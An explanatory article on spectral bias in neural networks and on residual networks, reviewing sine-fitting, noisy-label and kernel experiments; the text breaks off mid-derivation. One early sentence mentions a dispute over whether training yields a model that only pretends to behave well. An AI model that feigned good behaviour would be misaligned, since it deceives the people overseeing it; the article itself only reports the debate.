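# Spectral bias in neural networks and residual networks as ensembles of shallow networks

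## Frequency, gradient descent and residual connections

Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying part of a target function before the rapidly varying part. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection, instead of replacing the input. Both bear on which function training produces, since a large network could compute many functions that fit the same training data.

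Spectral bias and the view of residual networks as ensembles have separate origins. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced residual networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to make very deep networks trainable. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed reading such a network as a collection of many paths of different lengths. Two groups reported spectral bias in 2018, one around Zhi-Qin John Xu and the other Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, whose *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* appeared in conference proceedings in 2019. They wanted to know why networks that can memorise random data still do well on real data. Both ideas later came up in a dispute over which functions training is likely to produce, and in particular whether it is likely to produce a model that only pretends to behave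 well.

### Parameters, training and what the data leave open

A neural network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one or more numbers. Its output, usually written f_θ(x), also depends on a second list of numbers, the parameters θ, which stay fixed while the network is in use. With different parameters, the same architecture computes a different function.

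The networks that Rahaman and colleagues analyse alternate two operations. One is an affine map, Wx + b, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b. The weights and biases are the parameters. The other is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Without the ReLU, a stack of affine maps would collapse into a single affine map and depth would add nothing. A network with one input and one hidden layer of m units shows what the ReLU contributes:

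f(x) = c + a_1 max(0, w_1 x + b_1) + … + a_m max(0, w_m x + b_m)

Each term is flat on one side of the point x = −b_j/w_j and a straight slope on the other, so the sum is a line that bends in at most m places. With more inputs and more layers, the network is still linear within each of many flat-sided regions, and the pieces join without gaps. Rahaman and colleagues also cite the converse, that every continuous function made of linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network. Since enough small straight pieces can approximate any continuous curve, the architecture by itself rules out very few functions.

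Training picks the parameters. It needs a set of examples (x_i, y_i) and a loss, a number that grows as the outputs miss the examples. A common choice is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²

The gradient of the loss L is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. In practice, most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. Each step changes the outputs only through the parameters, so a step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at many others.

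The first of these leaves many functions possible. Suppose the training data are ten measurements, evenly spaced over one cycle at x = 0, 2π/10, 4π/10 and so on, that lie exactly on the curve sin(x). They also lie exactly on sin(11x), which oscillates eleven times over the interval instead of once, because at those ten points 11x differs from x by a whole number of turns. Both curves have zero loss, as do infinitely many others. Networks can fit even random pairings of inputs and outputs with perfect accuracy, as Rahaman and colleagues recall from earlier work, so we can't assume that a network is too limited to represent the more erratic curves.

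So the choice of function must depend on something other than the data. This is called inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to arrive at some kinds of function rather than others. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory texts on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs how energetic they feel at various times, joins the entries with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. With dense enough entries, the result is good between them, but the extended lines rise or fall forever, so no amount of data will make this method predict a daily rhythm.

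A neural network's bias is less explicit. The squared error has no term that favors smooth curves over jagged ones, so if training still yields smooth curves, the cause must be how parameters map to functions or the path gradient descent takes through the parameters. Researchers call this an implicit bias, and *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) classes spectral bias as one form of it.

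### The frequency of a function

Fourier decomposition rewrites a function as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how fast it oscillates) and an amplitude (how tall it is). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, use about the simplest case there is:

y(x) = sin(x) + sin(2x)

In the curve sin(x) + sin(2x), the slow wave completes one cycle as x runs from 0 to 2π, and the fast one completes two. We can recover the amplitude of the wave with frequency k from the curve alone by multiplying the curve by sin(kx), averaging the product from 0 to 2π, and doubling the result. For k = 1, the product is sin²(x) + sin(x)sin(2x). The first term averages one half, and the second averages zero because its positive and negative parts cancel, so the result is 1, the amplitude of the slow wave. The result is also 1 for k = 2, and it is 0 for k = 3. The list of amplitudes at all frequencies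 is the function's spectrum. In general, we also need cosines, because waves can start at different points in their cycle. Gentle curves have most of their spectrum at low frequencies, while jumps and sharp corners need high ones.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes spectral bias in terms of the error, which is the difference between the network's output and the target. During training, the low-frequency parts of the error shrink much faster than the high-frequency parts. The high-frequency error often stays sizeable even after the loss has almost stopped falling. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the output first resembles sin(x) and only later sin(x) + sin(2x).

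Strictly, this is a claim about speed, but the order in which a network learns frequencies can also determine which function it ends up with. In the example with ten measurements, a network that learns low frequencies first will get close to sin(x) while it still has almost nothing at frequency eleven. By then the error at all ten points is nearly zero, so the gradient is too, and training almost stops. With a hundred measurements, sin(x) and sin(11x) would no longer coincide at the data, so if the true function were sin(11x), the network would still have to learn the higher frequency, only later.

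A function of many inputs has a frequency along each input. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only the zeros and ones. Each image has 784 pixels, so a classifier is a function from 784 numbers to one. A frequency of this function is a list (k_1, …, k_784), where k_i measures how rapidly the output changes as the brightness of pixel i changes. If the function has strong components at high k_i, a small change to that pixel can change the output a lot. A familiar case is adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a classifier's answer.

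Nobody can compute such a spectrum in full, because the number of frequency lists to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so researchers measure proxies. Xu and colleagues compute a one-dimensional spectrum along the direction in image space in which the data vary most. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blend one image into another and record how the output fluctuates along the way. All reported results about the function frequency of image classifiers rely on proxies like these, so two studies that seem to disagree may have measured different proxies.

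### Function frequency and image frequency

Many summaries of spectral bias confuse function frequency with image frequency, an older use of the term from image processing. Image frequency is a property of the input and describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours within a single picture. A blank grey picture has only the frequency zero, while sharp edges and fine textures contribute high frequencies. Function frequency is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs, so one cannot determine it from a picture.

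A function that responds mainly to high image frequencies can have low frequency as a function of the pixels, and the reverse is also possible. For example, one function overlays a checkerboard of single-pixel squares on an image, adds up the brightness on the white squares and subtracts the brightness on the black ones. It responds to the finest texture an image can hold, which is the highest image frequency, and hardly at all to smooth shading. But it is linear in the pixels, so it does not oscillate. A second function outputs sin(500b), where b is the average brightness of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends only on the image's zero-frequency part, but it oscillates about eighty times as the image goes from black to white. A bias towards low function frequency would favour the first function over the second, whereas the statement "networks learn coarse shapes before fine detail"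 would suggest the opposite.

Papers disagree on whether networks also learn low image frequencies first. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency from function frequency, then extends the low-first principle to both. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes "wide misconceptions" on this point and limits the principle to function frequency. On this account, which image frequencies a network learns first depends on the dataset.

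An experiment by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggests how both views could look right to their proponents. They added a disturbance α(1 + sin(2πf⟨X, V⟩)) to the training labels, where ⟨X, V⟩ measures how strongly the image X contains a chosen pattern V. The pattern sets the image frequency and the number f sets the function frequency, so one can vary either while holding the other fixed. Their networks, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, most readily learned disturbances that followed low image frequencies, which dominate natural photographs. Anyone who works with photographs will therefore tend to see coarse features learned early. That fits the view that the dataset sets the order, but it is no reason to expect the same from data with a different make-up. From here on, "frequency" alone means function frequency.

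### The residual block

Kaiming He and colleagues started from the observation that, on CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one. Its error was also higher on the training data, so overfitting could not be the reason. A 56-layer network can match the 20-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. A solution at least as good as the shallow network's therefore exists, but gradient descent was failing to find it.

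Their remedy was to make passing the input through unchanged the easy case. If a few layers ought to compute some function H(x), let them compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and add x back afterwards. To leave the input alone, the layers now need only drive their weights towards zero. In the notation of Veit and colleagues, with y_(i-1) for what enters block i and f_i for what its layers compute, a residual block is

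y_i = y_(i-1) + f_i(y_(i-1))

where an ordinary network would have y_i = f_i(y_(i-1)). The addition costs no extra parameters. (In the original design a ReLU followed the addition; the later version that Veit and colleagues study keeps it inside f_i.) On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.94% to 28.54% and lowered that of residual networks from 27.88% to 25.03%. He and colleagues also found that the trained f_i generally had small outputs, so that each block made a modest correction to what it received.

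Written out over n blocks, the output is a running sum:

y_n = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + … + f_n(y_(n-1))

Each block adds its contribution to the final output, and substituting for y_1, y_2 and the rest gives the many paths that Veit and colleagues describe.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also uses residual connections. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in a text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, put a residual connection around each part. Each layer therefore contains two residual blocks, and a model with L layers adds 2L terms to the initial encoding of the text.

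Transformers also normalise, meaning that they rescale a list of numbers to a standard size, and *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes that different designs do this at different points. The original transformer normalised after each addition, which rescales the whole running sum every time. In the PreNorm arrangement, which Su (2026) describes in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, each part reads a normalised copy of the sum and adds its output to the unnormalised sum. The formula above holds exactly only in this arrangement.

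This scheme hardly changed for about a decade. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observe that f_i went from convolutions to attention and feed-forward networks while the addition around it kept its original form. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, still call the scheme the backbone of modern large language models, but some of the largest recent models have begun to modify it. One complaint, which Li and colleagues describe, is that giving every term in the sum a weight of one dilutes the contribution of later blocks as depth grows.

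DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4 models with several parallel running sums, which learned matrices mix at every block. The matrices have non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one. Xie and colleagues had found why some such restriction is needed. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unrestricted matrices, their measure of signal growth across the layers peaked at about 3,000, whereas plain addition would keep it at 1. Kimi reports using Attention Residuals instead in Kimi K3. Su explains that with this method, each part of a layer reads a learned weighted average of earlier outputs rather than a sum that counts them all equally. Most of the theory and nearly all the experiments on residual networks concern the plain sum, so applying them to DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3 requires a further argument.

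## Evidence that networks learn low frequencies first

Spectral bias is a claim about the order in which training removes errors, and testing it requires a target function with a known spectrum. Such a target is easy to construct as a one-dimensional curve, but practically impossible to obtain for a photograph classifier. Researchers therefore began with sums of sine waves, then looked for indirect signs of the same order in real data.

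### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network, six layers deep with 256 units per layer, on a sum of ten waves:

λ(z) = Σ A_i sin(2πk_i z + φ_i)

The frequencies k_i were 5, 10, 15, ..., 50, the phases φ_i were random, and the training data were 200 evenly spaced points between z = 0 and z = 1. That density is enough to distinguish every frequency below 100, so the data captured the fast waves as well as the slow ones. Training ran for 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Every step used all 200 points to avoid the randomness of small batches. Every 100 steps, the researchers computed the spectrum of the network's output and divided each amplitude by the corresponding amplitude in the target. They averaged the results over ten runs with different phases.

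With all amplitudes equal to 1, the network fitted frequency 5 first and the others roughly in ascending order. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. A wave's share of the squared error grows with the square of its amplitude, so failing to fit the frequency-50 wave now added a hundred times as much error as failing to fit the frequency-5 wave. The network still fitted the low frequencies first, even though they contributed much less to the loss.

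They also trained networks to fit a single spike at x = 0.5, which is equally strong at every frequency. Adding layers helped the networks fit high frequencies considerably more than widening the layers did, and capping the size of the parameters kept the networks from fitting those frequencies.

At almost the same time, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, found the same order and named it the frequency principle. One of their targets was sin(x) + 2sin(3x) + 3sin(5x), rounded to multiples of 2 to turn the curve into a staircase. Again, the higher-frequency waves had larger amplitudes, and the network fitted the peaks of the spectrum from low frequency to high. They report the effect for networks with tens to thousands of units per layer and one to tens of hidden layers, for three training algorithms, and for both ReLU and tanh, a smooth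 S-shaped alternative to ReLU.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao's experiments also showed that learning low frequencies first depends on the network's initial output containing little high frequency. Initial parameters are usually drawn at random from a narrow range, which makes the initial output nearly flat. When they drew the weights with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the initial output fluctuated wildly. Both networks learned to fit the training data well, but only the one with small initial weights did well on test points in between. The training points were too far apart to constrain the highest frequencies, so the network with large initial weights kept the ones it started with.

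Some iterative methods get high frequencies right before low ones, so gradual improvement alone doesn't explain why networks do the opposite. In a 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, once with a neural network and once with the Jacobi method, which repeatedly recomputes each grid value from its neighbours. The network got the low frequencies right first, while the Jacobi method started with the high ones. Starting with the network and switching to the Jacobi method at a well-chosen moment avoided the slow phase of each.

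In a more recent test, Lu (2025) trained a three-layer ReLU network to fit sin(5x) + sin(20x) + sin(50x), using different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters (*Frequency Regularization*). The table gives the explained variance for each wave at the end of training, a measure of how well the output captures that wave (1 is perfect).

| Wave | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.001 | Weight decay 0.01 |
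|---|---|---|---|
| sin(5x) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(20x) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| sin(50x) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The first column agrees with the 2018 results. The other two suggest that weight decay strengthens the bias, though its effect did not always increase with frequency. The moderate penalty lowered the middle wave's score by 43% and the fastest wave's by 34%. Lu describes this as filtering out noise, but the fastest wave was part of the target that the network should have learned.

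### Disturbing a trained network

In their second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit waves of frequency 10 to 50, all with amplitude 1. After training, they moved its parameters a fixed distance in a random direction and measured the spectrum of the altered network, averaged over 100 such directions. They repeated this for larger and larger distances. The high frequencies faded at much smaller distances than the low ones.

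A ReLU network builds a wave out of straight pieces, and changing its parameters moves the points where the pieces meet. A shift of 0.01 is a tenth of a cycle for a wave of frequency 10 but half a cycle for one of frequency 50. If different pieces shift by different amounts, the high-frequency wave soon loses its shape while the low-frequency one is only slightly distorted. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that high frequencies need finely tuned parameters, which would mean that the networks expressing them occupy a small volume of parameter space.

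This finding is separate from the order of learning. The experiment examines only parameters near solutions that training had already found, and a function could be quick to learn but fragile once learned.

### Noisy labels on real images

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the full spectrum is out of reach, Rahaman and colleagues added a wave of known frequency to the labels. The task was to tell two kinds of digit apart, with labels 0 and 1, and the network trained on the corrupted label

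τ(x) = τ_0(x) + β sin(k‖x‖)

where τ_0 is the true label, ‖x‖ is the length of the image regarded as a list of 784 numbers, k is the frequency of the noise and β its height. They then measured the loss on other images with clean labels. If networks learn low frequencies first, slow noise should get into the network together with the true labels, and fast noise should arrive later.

The results matched. With low-frequency noise, a larger β raised even the lowest validation loss. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training and then rose, and the dip became more pronounced as the frequency increased. At k = 0.5, a high frequency in this set-up, increasing β hardly changed the minimum loss.

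In a fourth experiment, Rahaman and colleagues examined what the network had learned at the moment of the dip. They needed a substitute for the Fourier spectrum, so they used the eigenfunctions of the Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off with the distance between two images. These eigenfunctions are patterns over the training images, and any function on those images is a weighted sum of them. Ranked by eigenvalue, the patterns go from slowly to rapidly varying. The rank matches ordinary frequency well for 50 evenly spaced points on a line, but in 784 dimensions it is only a plausible proxy.

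This time the noise consisted mostly of the rapidly varying patterns. The validation loss reached its minimum after about 200 training iterations, when the network's spectrum matched the clean target's and still lacked those patterns. After that, the network learned the noise, and the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao objected that such noise contaminates the labels, and they used the original labels. They took 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the spectrum of the labels along the direction in which the images vary most. They then compared it with the spectrum of the network's output at the main peaks. Both a fully connected and a convolutional network captured the peaks in order from low to high frequency. But the test covers only one direction in an input space of 784 dimensions for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so it shows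 only a small part of the function's behaviour.

The 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues uses a better test. They replaced each image's label with an average over the labels of nearby images, weighted by distance, and called this the low-frequency part and whatever the averaging removed the high-frequency part. They split the network's output in the same way and compared the errors. For a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, the relative error of the low-frequency part fell much faster than that of the high-frequency part, including in VGG16, a large convolutional network of the kind people used in practice. This test covers all directions at once, but it divides frequencies into only two groups.

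These experiments also explain why it often helps to stop training early. Xu, Zhang and Xiao fitted a network to 300 points from a rounded sine wave with random noise added. The test loss fell and then rose, and when it was lowest the network had captured the main peak of the spectrum but little of the contaminated high-frequency part. The benefit depends on the signal being low-frequency, because stopping early also prevents the network from learning important high frequencies in the true function.

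### When the data lie on a curve

The frequencies discussed so far are defined over the whole space of possible inputs, but real inputs occupy only a small part of that space. Nearly every list of 784 brightness values looks like static, and pictures of digits may lie close to a thin, winding surface within the space, which researchers call the data manifold. Rahaman and colleagues asked how the shape of this surface affects what a network can learn easily.

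They used the simplest case, a closed curve in the plane. A point on it has a position z between 0 and 1, an angle of 2πz, and a distance from the centre of

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

For L = 0 the curve is a circle, and for larger L it is a flower with L petals. The network received a point's two plane coordinates and had to output a sum of waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200. This target was the same function of z for every curve. As the number of petals went from 0 to 4, 10 and 16, the bias towards low frequencies became clearly weaker and the error fell faster. In a classification task, more petals also gave higher accuracy on the same target.

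Suppose, for example, that the target is sin(2π·20z), which oscillates twenty times around the curve. If the curve is a circle, the network needs a function on the plane that oscillates twenty times around it. If the curve is a flower with 20 petals, the target equals 2(‖x‖ − 1) at every point of the curve, and this function simply increases at a constant rate with distance from the centre. In general, a network can express a high frequency along the data with a low frequency in its input space, provided that the data themselves wind rapidly through that space.

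This complicates the claim that networks learn slowly varying patterns first. The relevant frequency is that of the function over the whole input space, and the data do not determine it, because many functions agree on the curve but differ everywhere else. In one of the classification runs, two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters both reached nearly perfect accuracy on a 20-petal flower but gave quite different answers away from it. Predicting what a network will learn early would require knowing the most slowly varying function that fits the labels, and for photographs or text that takes knowledge of the data manifold that nobody has. A pattern that looks intricate in terms of features people care about, such as an object's pose, might vary slowly in pixel space, or vice versa.

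Rahaman and colleagues also tried to show the effect with realistic data. They assigned random numbers as labels to digits that a network had reconstructed from 64 features, and to vectors whose first 64 entries were random and the rest zero. Both sets of inputs have at most 64 dimensions, but only the set of vectors is flat, and its labels were harder to fit. This agrees with the flower experiments, but it is weaker evidence because the digits and vectors differ in more ways than curvature.

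### Function frequency in image classifiers

Telling two digits apart with a squared-error loss is a long way from how people train image classifiers. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the noisy-label test to all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and to six modern convolutional networks. A label in this setting is a list of ten probabilities, with 1 for the correct class. They let a wave determine how much of that probability to take away and spread evenly over the classes:

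ȳ = (1 − S(x)) y + S(x)/10

Here S(x) oscillates between 0 and some maximum as the length of the image vector changes. The gap between the validation losses on clean and noisy labels shows when the network starts to reproduce this wave. In one run with a frequency of 0.04, this happened around the 150th pass through the training data. Networks fitted waves of sufficiently low frequency almost immediately, but did not fit those of sufficiently high frequency within 250 passes. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, so their bias was weaker.

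This method alters the training labels and requires a new network for every setting, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used their blending method for the rest of the study. They recorded the class probabilities at 50 to 100 steps between two images, took the Fourier transform, and calculated what share of the transform lay above a fixed frequency. They did this separately for pairs of images from the same class and pairs from different classes.

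On CIFAR-10, the frequency between classes rose during training, as expected if networks add higher frequencies over time, while the frequency within a class fell. Networks with higher accuracy had a wider gap between the two. The gap also widened with more training data, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and self-distillation, where a network learns from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images, tended to widen the gap when mild, but strong Mixup narrowed it and also lowered accuracy.

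The interventions that raise accuracy tend to raise the learned function's frequency overall but lower it near the examples of each class. The network's answer has to change somewhere along a path from a cat to a truck, and an abrupt change contains more high frequencies than a gradual one. Higher frequency between classes may therefore mean only that the network switches more sharply at the boundary, without oscillating more. None of the interventions changed frequency alone, so we can't tell whether the frequency gap causes the higher accuracy or merely accompanies it. Given the flower experiments, it also matters that the measurement follows a straight line through pixel space, which probably leaves the data manifold because a half-and-half blend of two photographs is not itself a natural photograph.

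In ten pretrained ImageNet models, the gap between the frequency within classes and the frequency between them again grew during training. The fall within classes was less consistent, appearing in residual networks but not in CoATNets, which combine convolution with attention. In CoATNets, the frequency within classes rose, but more slowly than between them. ImageNet classes are more varied than those of CIFAR-10, and ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers, had higher frequencies in the more varied classes. A class of very different pictures may need a more complicated function.

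An earlier test by Rahaman and colleagues is consistent with smooth behaviour within classes. They searched for paths between CIFAR-10 images, including adversarial ones, that a 20-layer residual network put in the same class. Between every pair they tried, they found a path along which the network's classification never changed, and on average these paths were only 3% longer than a straight line. The paths would have had to be longer if the function were full of isolated pockets.

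### Which image frequencies classifiers use

Two papers that are easily mistaken for tests of spectral bias instead study which image frequencies classifiers rely on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 image into a coarse part and a fine part. They show eight images that a residual network classified correctly from the fine part but incorrectly from the coarse part, even though people can barely see the fine part and the coarse part looks to them almost the same as the original. The eight images were hand-picked, so they show that such cases exist but not that they are typical.

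Wang, Wu and colleagues trained the same network architecture on correct labels and on shuffled ones. With correct labels, the network learned coarse features first. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of heavily blurred training images correctly. With shuffled labels, it did not favor coarse features. Since the architecture was the same, the preference must have come from the link between images and labels. Networks trained only on the coarse parts of images reached 62% to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images, depending on the cut-off, while those trained only on the fine parts reached 9% to 20%. Guessing gives 10%. They conjecture that networks learn coarse features first simply because doing so reduces the loss fastest.

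Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, designed data that reversed the usual low-to-high learning order. They generated artificial images in four classes and restricted one class to a single band of image frequencies. A residual network learned that class first whichever band they chose, even the highest. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the network quickly learned zebras, whose stripes give them unusually strong middle and high image frequencies.

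A network takes what researchers call a frequency shortcut when it uses a small set of image frequencies to recognise a class and disregards much of the rest. To find such shortcuts, the researchers removed image frequencies one at a time, measured how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% that mattered most for a class. The network still recognised 80% of zebra pictures reduced to those frequencies, but it also labelled 12% of other pictures as zebras after the same filtering. In a further test with paintings, sketches and toys, the network was expected to classify horses as zebras because of their shape. It did so for 2 out of 70, though this is a harsh test because a horse is not a zebra. Larger networks and data augmentation removed some shortcuts and introduced others.

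The paper contrasts this with the finding that networks learn low frequencies first in regression, and states that nobody had verified that finding for classification. But the frequency principle experiments had already tested function frequency in classifiers, and the results on artificial images do not contradict the finding. A network can recognise a class by its high image frequencies by adding up the energy in that band, and this sum is a quadratic function of the pixels, which does not oscillate. Both papers are good evidence that the data determine which image features networks learn early, and that classifiers can depend on details that people overlook. Neither paper measured function frequency, so they are not evidence for or against spectral bias.

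Lu uses "frequency" in yet another sense, to describe variation within the 3×3 grids of weights in a residual network's first layer. Over training, the high-frequency energy of these weights grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. These measurements describe the filters the network applies to an image, and they also do not establish the function frequency of the classifier.

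### Scientific models and other architectures

Much of the recent work comes from scientific computing, where spectral bias causes practical problems. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the bias can help a network generalise in some tasks but hinders it in others that depend on fine-scale structure.

Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, looked for the bias in DeepONets, networks that predict how a physical system evolves from its starting state. One half of a DeepONet supplies a set of basic shapes, and the other half computes how much of each shape the answer contains. They replaced the first half with fixed shapes taken from the training data to measure the error for each shape separately. For the Korteweg–de Vries and Burgers equations, which describe waves and shocks, the network learned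 the amounts of the dominant, low-frequency shapes better than the rest. But dominant shapes also count for more in the loss, which could by itself explain the result. The 2018 sine experiment ruled out that explanation by using rising amplitudes, but this experiment does not rule it out. Heinlein and Taraz do not claim the bias for a third equation they studied, which describes advection and diffusion.

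The strength of the bias depends on the network's design. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, the choice of activation function matters a great deal, and the ReLU's kinks weaken the bias. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks depart further from the standard design by learning the curves they apply to their inputs instead of using a fixed function such as the ReLU. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which shallow networks of this type captured high-frequency signals within a few iterations, while standard networks did not. However, training can become unstable, and the network becomes more sensitive to noise if the learned curves are too finely adjustable.

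## Why low frequencies come first, and what changes the order

In the experiments, many networks learned low frequencies first, but we need to know the cause to predict when a new network will do the same. One explanation uses the shape of the functions that a ReLU network computes to bound how fast their high frequencies can change. A stronger explanation is based on gradient descent and predicts learning times, which researchers have checked. It also indicates which changes to the data, the network or the optimizer should weaken or reverse the order.

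### The spectrum of a ReLU network

The output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and is irregular only at the creases where they meet. For a network with a single input, the slope jumps at each crease, and the spectrum of a jump falls as 1/k, where k is the frequency. The output is the integral of its slope, and integrating a wave of frequency k divides its amplitude by k, so a crease's contribution to the output's spectrum falls as 1/k².

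Rahaman and colleagues proved a version for any number of inputs d. At high frequencies, the Fourier transform of the network falls as k^(−d−1) in almost all directions, but it can fall as slowly as k^(−2) in directions perpendicular to a crease. For a classifier of 784-pixel images, the exponent is −785 in almost all directions. The rates differ because a wave that runs straight across a crease has the same phase all along it, so the contributions along the crease add up. If the wave crosses at a slant, its phase varies along the crease and most of the contributions cancel. Even the slower rate requires more than continuity. The function √|x| is continuous, and smooth except at zero, but its spectrum falls only as k^(−1.5).

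The theorem describes a network with fixed parameters, so it does not by itself explain the order in which a network learns frequencies. To explain that order, Rahaman and colleagues first consider the size of the weights. The numerator in their formula is at most the number of linear pieces times the steepest slope, and the steepest slope is at most the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, which delays the high frequencies. In the sine-fitting experiments, the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

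They also bound the speed of learning. By the chain rule, the amplitude at frequency k changes at the rate

|df̃(k)/dt| = |df̃(k)/dθ| · |dθ/dt| = O(k^(−Δ))

where Δ lies between 1 and d, depending on the direction. The speed of the parameters, |dθ/dt|, is the same for every k, while the effect of a parameter on f̃(k) shrinks as k grows.

This suggests the observed order but does not prove it. The bound is an upper limit, so it restricts how fast very high frequencies can be learned but does not guarantee that low ones are learned quickly. The constant hidden in O(k^(−Δ)) depends on the parameters, which change during training. The bound also describes large k, so it does not establish whether frequency 5 is learned before frequency 10. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, point out that results of this type concern gradients or changes during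 training, not how long the error at a given frequency takes to fall below a threshold.

A model can also respond weakly at high frequencies because it can represent only a small share of the wave, or because it learns that share slowly. More training helps only with slow learning. For models that add up fixed functions with trainable coefficients, Wang and Gu write the rate at which the error at a frequency drives its own correction as the product of the share the model can represent and the average speed at which it learns that share. Lower frequencies do not always converge faster in these models, and Wang and Gu prove the usual order only for pairs of frequencies that meet certain conditions.

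Smooth activation functions penalise high frequencies more heavily than the ReLU does. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, review a calculation for a tanh network with one input and one hidden layer. If w_j is the input weight of unit j, the error at frequency k contributes to that unit's gradient roughly in proportion to

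exp(−π|k| / 2|w_j|)

This factor is nearly 290,000 times smaller for sin(5x) than for sin(x) when w_j = 0.5, but only 23 times smaller when w_j = 2. So we should expect a weaker bias in networks with large initial weights, even apart from the high frequencies already in their initial output.

### Splitting the error into modes

To predict learning times, we need to follow the outputs during training. Take n training examples and the loss ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)², and suppose that gradient descent takes steps small enough to treat training as continuous. The chain rule then gives the change in the output at any input x:

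df(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

K(x, x') = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x')

K is the neural tangent kernel, which compares how the outputs at two inputs respond to each parameter. If changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction, K is large, and correcting one output also changes the other.

K depends on the parameters, so it usually changes during training. But Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width if the weights are scaled suitably. In a very wide network, each parameter needs to change only slightly, so the output remains almost linear in the parameters, though not in x.

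With a constant kernel, the errors at the training points follow a simple law. Put them into a list e, and put the values K(x_i, x_j) into a matrix K. Then

de/dt = −ηKe

Suppose there are two training points, and K is 1 for each point with itself and 0.9 between the two. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, correcting either one also reduces the error in the other, and the shared error shrinks at the rate 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If one output is too high and the other equally too low, correcting either one increases the error in the other, and the error shrinks at the rate 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The shared error therefore shrinks at 19 times the rate of the difference. Low frequencies come first for the basic reason that neighbouring inputs usually have similar gradients, and a slowly varying function takes similar values at those inputs.

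The same decomposition works for any number of points. The matrix K has n eigenvectors, patterns of error that K merely multiplies by a number. We call the patterns modes and the numbers their eigenvalues λ_k. Any error is a sum of modes, and the amount c_k of each mode evolves on its own:

c_k(t) = c_k(0) exp(−ηλ_k t)

The time to reach a given relative accuracy is thus proportional to 1/λ_k. If λ_k falls as 1/k², frequency 10 takes 100 times as long as frequency 1. When the network has reduced the error at frequency 1 to 5%, 97% of the error at frequency 10 remains. A higher learning rate would not close the gap, because all modes share the same learning rate η, and gradient descent becomes unstable once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which belongs to the fastest mode.

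### Circles and spheres

Nothing so far has connected the modes with sines and cosines. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, supply that connection for data spread evenly over a circle or sphere. They analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer and train only the first layer's weights and biases. For two inputs at an angle θ to each other, the kernel is

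K(θ) = (1/4π)(cos θ + 1)(π − |θ|)

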